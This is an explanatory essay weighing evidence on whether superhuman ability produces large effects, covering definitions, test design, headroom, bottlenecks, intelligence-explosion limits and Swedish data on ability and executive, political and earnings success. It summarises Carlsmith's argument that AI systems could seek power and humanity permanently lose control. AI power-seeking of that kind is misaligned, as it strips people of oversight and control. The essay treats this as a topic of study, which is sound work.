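# Is there evidence that superhuman intelligence in any domain has large effects on the world?

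## What counts as superhuman and what counts as a large effect

Superhuman intelligence is the ability to do some kind of mental work better than people can. Machines have had it in narrow areas for a long time. Computers outdo everyone at arithmetic, and in 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Whether such ability has large effects outside the task is a separate question. It matters because many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe assume that a system much better than people at thinking would also be able to change the world on a large scale. That assumption is an empirical claim, and the evidence on it comes from subjects as different as chess, colonial history and weather forecasting.

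Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds a six-premise argument for catastrophe on a background picture in which intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force for transforming their surroundings. Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine are his examples of what human minds have done so far. The inference from intelligence to large effects has four steps:

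1. Superiority: a system exceeds people at some cognitive ability.
2. Use: the system, or somebody who runs it, puts the ability to work outside a test.
3. Outcomes: events turn out differently as a result.
4. Control: the power to decide outcomes moves, to the system or to the people behind it.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. Chess engines play better than humans and are in constant use, but they mostly change the outcomes of chess games. A better medical test could save many lives without changing who runs the hospitals.

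Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different steps. Games and mathematical problems can establish superiority but little else. Persuasion experiments and scored forecasts also test superiority, and they give some evidence on outcomes, since a changed mind or a trading profit is itself an outcome. AI systems in routine use for weather, proteins and software bear on use and outcomes. So do differences in ability among people, which show how much better the more able do when everyone has roughly the same tools. Most of the evidence on control comes from history. Computer intrusion bears on all four steps, because anyone who breaks into a machine gains some control over it. Theory covers how steeply outcomes rise with ability, which depends partly on headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible.

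Carlsmith requires a system to outperform the best humans at tasks that grant significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A chess engine fails this condition however well it plays. The definition builds in part of the inference from superhuman capability to large effects, because it assumes that some tasks grant significant power. It leaves open how much power each task grants. Carlsmith adds that this can change dramatically as society and technology change.

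### Superhuman compared with whom

Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on which person or group it is compared with, and whether they can use tools. Researchers have chosen different comparison groups. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a well-educated adult, by which the language model GPT-5 scores 57%. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The "Levels of AGI" scale, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, compares systems with skilled adults and calls a system "superhuman" only if it outperforms all of them.

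Even with fixed thresholds, people can disagree about where a system belongs on a scale. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the DeepMind levels and calls AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the levels but puts AlphaGo one level lower, at "virtuoso", which covers systems at the 99th percentile or above. One difficulty is identifying the best human. Chess has a rating list and a world champion, but social judgement has no equivalent, and the top scorer in a sample of volunteers may be far worse than the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

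An AI system can appear superhuman simply because the human baseline is weak. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. That baseline came mostly from crowdworkers, who on nearly all the tasks answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered, in one case 3% of the test. On one task, their pay averaged $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues contrast this with Deep Blue's match against Kasparov and the *Jeopardy!* match in which IBM's Watson faced the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, developers should now report the human scores, their statistical uncertainty, and any differences between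 the human and AI versions of the test.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the most demanding human comparison in the range. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the standard would change whenever people got better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

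Whether a machine counts as superhuman can depend on which of these comparators is used. Two examples are a pocket calculator that multiplies five-digit numbers and the AI system that OpenAI used to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, a feat that Genewein and colleagues list. Many of the manuscripts were formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

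| Human comparator | Pocket calculator | OpenAI's mathematical system |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Superhuman | Superhuman |
| Best individual | Superhuman once the numbers are in; a champion at mental arithmetic may come close if typing time counts | Superhuman in volume; in depth, only if it solves problems that the best mathematicians tried and could not |
| Expert team | Superhuman in the time for one product; a large enough office of clerks could match the number of products per hour | Unclear: a whole field of mathematicians also turns out hundreds of papers |
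| Experts with ordinary tools | Not superhuman, since the calculator is an ordinary tool | Depends on whether the tools include the system itself |

The last row usually matters most for effects on the world. Experts already have software, colleagues and laboratories, so a new system's contribution is its margin over experts who use these resources.

### Speed, number, quality and breadth

Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of much of this debate, distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best at work that divides into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or becomes better organised. Large corporations work the same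 way but do not qualify, because Bostrom requires a collective to far outperform every existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that such a system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

The distinction between speed and quality holds in practice, though it is less clear in theory. A person with paper and unlimited time could carry out any computation one step at a time, but some computations would take far longer than a lifetime.

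The three forms face different obstacles. Extra speed helps little where an experiment takes a year, and Genewein and colleagues list the real-time pace of the physical world among the limits on any ASI. Extra copies help little when the work has to be done in sequence. The effects of extra quality are the hardest to estimate, since by definition people have no experience of doing the tasks it would make possible. Software can in principle have more of all three. Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing power speeds up an AI's internal processing and enlarges its working memory, and that an AI, unlike a person, can be copied together with everything it has learned.

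Breadth is a separate dimension from all of these. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, coined the term "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. A plainer term is "narrow superhuman system". Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as ASIs. They describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

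The existing evidence thus comes from systems that are superhuman at some things and ordinary or poor at others, and it could lead us to underestimate or overestimate what a general system could do. A narrow system leaves the rest of the job to people, so a bottleneck (a slow or scarce step that holds back the whole process) may limit its effect, whereas a general system might remove the bottleneck by taking over the remaining steps. Engineers also tend to build narrow systems for tasks with plentiful data and clear feedback, so success at those tasks may make success at running a war or a government seem more likely than it is.

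### A fair test for each ability

Burnell and colleagues recommend that comparisons between people and machines give both the same instructions, response format and tools, and use private questions so that no system has seen them in training. Even under these rules, an exam designed for people can be a poor test of a machine. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) cautions against reading much into GPT-4's results on the American bar exam. It argues that such exams are informative about people only because those who score well tend to have other abilities too, which a machine with the same score may lack.

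Superhuman ability is easiest to establish in calculation because the answers can be checked. A fair test needs only new problems, a clock, and a decision about whether the people may use paper. Mathematical proof is nearly as easy to test, since a proof checker can verify whether an argument is valid. But it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving, so the most convincing test uses problems that good mathematicians had already tried to solve.

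Whether current models have superhuman memory depends on which kind of memory is tested. Genewein and colleagues note that the models have memorised large parts of the internet, which no person could do. But *A Definition of AGI* tested models up to GPT-5 and found critical deficits in long-term storage of new material. For a fair test, evaluators have to specify which ability they are measuring. They also have to cut off outside help because, as Burnell and colleagues observe, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look things up.

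Superhuman ability is easy to judge in games because the rules determine who wins. In any zero-sum game, a series of matches against the best living players, under the same rules and time limits, is enough to show whether a system is superhuman.

In a fair test of prediction, human and machine must record their forecasts before the event, have information up to the same date, and answer many questions, because luck can decide the result when there are only a few. A demanding test compares the machine with a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events) or, better, a group of them. Some outcomes are partly random or unknowable, so no forecaster can get below a certain irreducible error. Even a strong machine may therefore beat the best people by only a small margin, because little room for improvement was left.

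Testing whether a machine is superhuman at persuasion requires a randomised experiment with a control group and a human comparator who persuades for a living and has the same time, information and incentive as the machine. Agreement on a questionnaire straight after a conversation is much weaker evidence than money given or a vote cast a month later.

"Superhuman" is hard to define for strategy and social judgement because most strategic situations outside games are not zero-sum. Two negotiators can both do well or both do badly, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be superhuman. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a superhuman system as one that outperforms people in some game and never does worse than people in any. To address this problem, it adds that the system must never play a strategy that human experts judge below average.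 That condition relies on people to judge a system that is supposed to exceed them. A fairer test of strategy would put people and systems in the same role many times, with varied partners and opponents, and compare how well they achieve their own stated aims.

The answer keys for tests of social judgement have the same problem. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, a paper whose abstract appears in *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), points out that researchers often treat human labels as the truth, which assumes that no machine trained on them can be better than the labellers. If three people decide that a speaker on a video is lying, a system that disagrees loses marks even when it is right. Researchers can avoid this by scoring against something that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the speaker lied.

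### How large is a large effect

Effects also need a scale, and four levels are enough for sorting the evidence:

1. Within the activity: the system does the task better, and the change stops there.
2. Across a field: practitioners in general work differently or get different results, as when a new instrument changes what a science can study.
3. On an economy or population: output, incomes, health or deaths change for large numbers of people.
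4. On who holds control: some person, group or machine gains the ability to decide matters that others decided before.

A large effect is one at the field level or above. Carlsmith's argument goes through the upper levels in order. In one premise, AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and in the next, this grows until humanity permanently loses power. But the levels don't have to come in order. Carlsmith notes that people could lose control without the economy first growing at any particular rate, and the Black Death, which Sotos cites, caused demographic collapse across Europe with no intelligence behind it.

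A definition of the cause can also include the effect. Some writers use "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Carlsmith declines to use the term as a threshold of capability because such a transformation is the result he is trying to forecast. The claim that transformative AI would transform the world is true by definition, so it is not evidence about superhuman ability.

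The size of an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If a system proves a theorem that a team would have proved a year later, mathematicians get the proof a year earlier. If a trading program wins a million dollars from other traders, its owner gains that money, but the economy as a whole may gain nothing. If fast-growing firms adopt AI first, growth that was already under way will look like an effect of AI when adopters are compared with other firms. Randomised experiments are designed to isolate the effect, but historical cases mostly can't, so claims based on them deserve more doubt.

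Sotos applies the same subtraction to the risk of extinction. Suppose that N people each have the means to end civilisation, and that each has an independent probability P of doing so in any year. The median number of years that civilisation lasts is then

LD₅₀ = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

In Sotos's model, if each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization's median lifespan is 231 years. Adding one more actor with the same chance, human or machine, shortens that by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 such biologists, adding one more actor shortens the median by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence could matter very little.

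Sotos's conclusion depends heavily on the machine's P. He also considers a system with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 additional biologists. Adding that system to the original 3,000 people lowers the median in his formula from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely and closer than murderous software. He may be right, but the dispute is then about how many people have the means to end civilisation and how much more dangerous the machine would be than each of them, and nobody has good numbers for either.

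### Capability and power

Capability is how well a system can do a task under test conditions. Power is the ability to change one's environment or to control what others do. Carlsmith counts anything useful to many agents with different aims as power, including money, allies, computers and weapons.

Sotos separates intelligence from its effects with an anatomical comparison. A "central system" does the thinking, and "peripheral systems" act on the world. A mind with no peripherals, not even words, can harm nobody. Joseph Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. The same brain in Switzerland could not have killed them. Snakes have tiny brains and kill about a hundred thousand people a year. Sotos infers that the danger comes from the peripherals, and that a person with a savant program and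 access to the right peripherals could pose nearly as great a threat as any superintelligence could.

The examples show that power can exist without much capability, but they don't rule out great capability leading to power. Stalin gained control of the security apparatus through political manoeuvre, and Carlsmith's list includes strategy, persuasion and hacking because they are ways of acquiring peripherals that one does not yet have. It is still unclear how much control superhuman skill at them would give. Sotos's argument about delay is stronger, because a plan that needs seven billion doses of a virus has to wait until somebody has made them, no matter who thought of the plan.

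A related dispute concerns the word "intelligence". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses it in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports their argument and rejects it. The first premise of the standard case is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon hold that this premise concerns general intelligence, a collection of abilities that matches or exceeds the human level in every relevant respect. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They hold that this one concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. They argue that a system with superhuman general intelligence would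 also be superhuman at ethics and would notice that turning humanity into paperclips is wrong.

Häggström answers that such a system could think about its goals, but would judge any change by the goals it already had. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by considering which choice leads to more paperclips. He regards all intelligence as instrumental because he can think of no aspect of it that does not serve some goal. He allows that objective moral truths, if they exist, would leave some of this unsettled.

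Häggström's position is attractive as a reply about goals, but it makes the effects of intelligence harder to test. One definition of instrumental intelligence in his paper, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, the claim that more intelligence brings more influence over outcomes is close to a tautology, and no observation could count against it. The empirical question becomes whether a system that beats people on tests has intelligence of this kind. Carlsmith keeps the claim testable by using "intelligence" only for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly excluding the achievement of objectives. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties of the sort Carlsmith means. They see good theoretical reasons to expect each one to matter for real-world performance,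 but acknowledge that empirical work has yet to demonstrate this.

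## Theoretical reasons to expect large or small returns to greater ability

The returns to ability are how much outcomes improve when ability increases. If they are large, a system moderately better than people at research or strategy could achieve far more than people do. The theoretical case for large returns starts from the limits of the human brain, and the case for small returns starts from the nature of the tasks, since greater ability may not help much with many of them.

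### The limits of the brain

Carlsmith argues that human abilities such as planning, learning and communicating are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". Even large groups with good technology depend on human brains, each of which has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second. Following Bostrom, Carlsmith compares brains with computers, whose clocks tick about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Optical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses. A supercomputer can be as big as a warehouse and runs without fatigue, and engineers can edit artificial systems far more easily than brains.

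Carlsmith also points to the variation in cognitive ability among people and across species, and to the tasks at which machines already match or beat people. All this makes it hard to believe that the human brain is about as good as a mind can get.

The argument is weaker on returns because the figures describe inputs, and a clock that ticks ten million times faster doesn't produce plans that are ten million times better. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) adapts an image from the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near a fundamental limit, but also none to think that the limit is far above it. Carlsmith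 himself cautions that large effects may require machines to take over more of human thinking than his six-premise argument assumes.

### Headroom

How much a better mind can achieve at a task depends on how much room for improvement the task leaves. Grace (2022) guesses in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that there is a lot of room in the domains that matter, but regards the question as open.

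Some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. A careful person already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine can at best draw against them. Some products are also already so good that further improvement hardly matters. Grace estimates that the fork has 95% of its possible value, so even a perfect designer could improve it by only about a twentieth. Other tasks leave little room because they are too hard for anyone. Grace doubts, for example, that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

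Grace expects a lot of headroom above human performance where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. She notices that she thinks about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water, and a mind better suited to the subject might do much better. Headroom is also likely in tasks where finishing twice as fast is twice as good and the speed of thinking limits how quickly the work gets done.

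Contests give reasons to expect both large and small returns to greater ability. A player can always gain by getting further ahead of the opponent, so in that sense the returns never run out. But the total prize in a zero-sum contest is fixed, so if both sides invest in better AI, neither ends up better off. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before.

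When only one side has the advantage, a small edge can be decisive over many rounds. A side that wins 55% of independent rounds will win the majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. Traders benefit from this more than generals do, because wars are few and opponents learn between battles.

The room for improvement also depends on how ability is measured. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of reliability. As a system's accuracy approaches 100%, the average time between its failures approaches infinity, so the same progress looks like a small final gain on the first measure and unlimited growth on the second. Which measure matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Cutting an error rate from 1% to 0.1% is a minor convenience in a spam filter, but in a hospital it could prevent nine-tenths of the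 deaths those errors cause.

### Technology and irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for small returns in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argue that people are powerful because of their technology. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate, which makes them "superintelligent" by comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as another such technology, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

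They make an exception for chess, where a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If the human always defers, the team scores exactly as well as the machine alone, so comparing their scores makes the machine appear to have no advantage even though it makes every decision. The human's contribution is therefore better evidence of who controls outcomes than the team's score.

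Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess. In many others, they argue, the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They make two predictions:

- Forecasting: AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
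- Persuasion: AI will also not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Both predictions are imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quantify "meaningfully" or set a date for a test. They also admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration (when events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time) or limited patience in persuasion. If a machine won only because it was better calibrated or more patient, it would be unclear whether the prediction had failed.

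Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about persuading people to act against their self-interest, which also rules out much of the evidence on persuasion. They give little weight to tests in which people only report a new belief. They also give little weight to a test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their prediction about forecasting after the release of GPT-5, in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They were answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that there is no reason to think people reached the maximum, because evolution on the African savanna never selected them for accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological maximum. They say the irreducible error can change, because better polls and better training both lower it, and AI may help with the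 training. They argue that forecasting needs little computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost all the accuracy available.

This clarification makes the prediction more plausible, but testing it now requires a fixed limit on the human team's tools, like the 2010 limit that Genewein and colleagues set. The original wording, "simple automated tools", suggests tools much less capable than the latest AI.

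Alexander has also tried to estimate how much headroom forecasting has left. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he uses a scale on which professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He then considers three analogies for how far AI might get:

| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | Highest score | Average forecast for an event that will happen, where a prediction market is at 50% |
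|---|---|---|
| The lead of prediction markets over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess engines over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls some of this napkin maths, and none of the analogies takes account of how predictable politics is. But the estimates help clarify the disagreement. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%, but even his most generous estimate moves a coin-flip question only from 50% to 62%. Whether a lead of four to twelve percentage points is "meaningful" depends on its use. It could make a trader rich, but a government planning for a war would still face most of the uncertainty it faces now.

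### Bottlenecks

Even a perfect answer may take a long time to have an effect. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and that a machine does the thinking s times faster. The rest of the project still takes as long as before, so the new duration is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one. Therefore

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. Even instantaneous thought can't speed up the project by more than 1/(1 − p):

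| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Instantaneous thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 times | 1.42 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes up 30% of a ten-year project, the project would still take at least seven years however much thinking improved. The first tenfold improvement would provide almost all of the time saved.

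Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that the other steps are often slow. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass people at chess. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make the cars safer before letting them collect data in harder conditions. Electricity did not clearly raise factory productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in medicine and economic policy.

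One reply is that better thinking can shorten the other steps too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response to the essay, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. So the two decades reflect how much experience the cars' software needed, and a system that learned more from each mile would need fewer miles. In the formula, this reduces the part that better thinking was assumed not to affect. If a laboratory with a thinking share of 0.3 designed its experiments well enough to skip half of the remaining work, the greatest possible speed-up would double, from 1.43 to 2.86.

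The AI Futures Project also expects advanced AI to help with bureaucratic obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their guide that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think many of these limits should stay. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what people will permit. A drug trial takes years partly because a disease takes time to develop and partly because regulators insist on caution. An AI system might persuade regulators to allow a faster trial, but researchers would still have to wait for the disease to develop.

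Another reply is that many copies of a system can work in parallel. A thousand copies could run a thousand projects or test every promising design at once. But they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same equipment. Ord discusses a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones in which the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times faster if λ is 1, but only ten times faster if λ is 0.5.

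### Chaos and computational complexity

Some systems resist prediction no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. Suppose that the error starts at e, doubles every d days, and ruins the forecast when it reaches E. The forecast then lasts for

d × log₂(E / e) days.

If the starting measurement becomes a thousand times more accurate, the forecast horizon grows by d × log₂(1,000), where d is the time errors take to double. That is about ten doubling times, or about 20 days if errors double every two days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

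This is a strong argument against very long forecasts, but it doesn't show that people are already near the limit. Some of today's errors may come from poor models of the system, which a better forecaster could fix without new measurements. People also often control things they can't predict far ahead. A pilot, for example, corrects for each gust as it comes, without a forecast of the whole flight. It is also uncertain whether wars and elections are chaotic in this strict sense. They are hard to forecast for a different reason, because the people involved can react to a forecast and change their plans. Ord includes both chaos and the behaviour of other agents among the things that might defeat even an optimal reasoner.

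Computational complexity can have a similar effect. If the number of steps in an exhaustive search doubles with each item added to the problem, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Walsh observes that the number of steps grows even faster for some problems, and that others are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. He acknowledges that many of these results concern the worst case. AI programs use shortcuts that often work well in practice, though he expects there to be limits to how good these shortcuts can get.

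Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the related argument that in open-ended environments, so many variables interact that no physical computer could evaluate every possible outcome. People can't either, so the argument rules out a perfect decision-maker but not one that is better than any person.

### Ceilings on an intelligence explosion

These limits could matter less if AI systems improved themselves quickly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, and that repeating the process would produce an "intelligence explosion". Walsh objects that each improvement may be smaller than the last. If the first adds half of the system's original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the original.

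Recent models of such an explosion reach different answers depending on how quickly ideas run out. In the version of Jones's model that Ord describes, AI systems do the research and A stands for their computational efficiency. With a fixed amount of hardware, A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β),

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is larger than β, growth is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists and AI researchers who use these models generally don't expect that to happen literally. They expect the equation to be a good description for a while and then to fail.

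Ord's main contribution is to show that even the equation overstates how explosive the growth can be. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real AI system has to finish designing, training or otherwise improving its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, so A can't reach infinity in that time, however much each cycle adds.

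A simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose that AI researchers double computing speed in two years, and that the faster computers then let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. After just under four years, computing speed has doubled five times, to 32 times its original level. It then doubles every month, growing by a factor of 4,096 each year. The minimum prevents computing speed from becoming infinite after four years, but speed still grows enormously until some other limit intervenes.

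Ord lists several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments and could lose a game that was stacked against it. The others are the energy and matter available in one solar system, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information in the training data. Flaws in the system that started the explosion could also stall it earlier. Ord thinks the explosion might stop well below the highest limit, so it is unsafe to assume that the result would be close to perfect rationality. Carlsmith's comparison between neurons and computers is mostly relevant to the higher limits and gives little guidance about a system that runs short of useful data.

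### What each view predicts

If returns are large, AI's lead should keep widening after it passes the best people at tasks with important consequences. AI forecasts of elections and wars would beat those of superforecaster teams by a growing margin, and AI persuaders would get people to act against their own interests more often than skilled human persuaders could. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI performance at both tasks should level off near that of a trained human team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading AI forecasters have probably matched superforecasters, as either view would lead us to expect at this stage.

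If greater ability has small returns in business, law and politics, we should see a series of short-lived advantages. Grace expects that consumers would soon grow resistant to better advertisements, and that a new corporate strategy would work only until rivals recognised it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that this already happens in legal services and scientific research, where competition absorbs gains from AI without much benefit to society. If returns are large, we should see leads that last even after competitors have had time to copy the leader's methods.

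Grace expects that if bottlenecks hold, science will have a brief golden age, after which progress will be fast only in fields where thinking was the slow step, which don't include medicine. The AI Futures Project's view implies that the other slow steps would also get shorter, with laboratories needing fewer trials for each discovery. The time from a promising compound to a tested drug would therefore distinguish these views better than the number of promising compounds.

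The same caution applies to the growth of AI. If a measure of capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but Ord shows that it needn't reach infinity in a finite time. He recommends tracking generation times directly and suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report them.

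## Differences in ability among people

If greater ability has large returns, the most able people should have unusually large effects on the world. The best data on this come from the Nordic countries, whose armed forces tested nearly every young man for decades. Researchers there can match a man's score at about 18 with his job and income in middle age.

### Chief executives and politicians

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the military test results of 1.3 million Swedish men to company records. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The cognitive ability test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

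The median head of a large company (more than about $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of the men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. In the formula that best predicted who would run a company, noncognitive ability had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Adams and colleagues calculate that, with these weights, a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

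These men were clever, but fewer than one in five were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. There were only about 150 of them, so if boards had chosen on test scores alone, all of them would have come from the top one in 8,000. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the ablest people don't want the pressure and uncertainty of the job. That can only be part of the explanation, because about 18,000 of the men with better traits were already working in management.

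The results for pay were similar. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits. Among chief executives, pay and company size rose almost linearly with the traits, but men with the same traits had very different careers. The traits predicted how an executive would run his company even less well.

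Politics also selects for ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. For men born between 1951 and 1980, it uses military scores for intelligence and leadership. Ability rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. A privileged upbringing can't explain the pattern, because politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, and their parents' incomes and occupations were close to those of the whole population.

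This is direct evidence that ability helps people gain control over public decisions. Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP, and many Swedes consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. But Dal Bó and colleagues found that mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in other elite occupations, so something other than measured ability must separate politicians from other successful professionals.

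### Top earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) used Swedish records for about 59,000 men to test whether the best-paid people are also the most intelligent. The men had taken the conscription test at 18 or 19 and had worked for 11 years around the age of 40 (sample description quoted in Wash Park Prophet, 2023). Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84% of people if scores follow a bell curve. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay, despite earning twice as much (Linköping University, 2023).

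Luck could produce such a plateau. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which simulated people go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people succeed nearly every time anyway, so early luck adds little to their record. There are many more moderately skilled people, and the lucky ones fill most of the top places.

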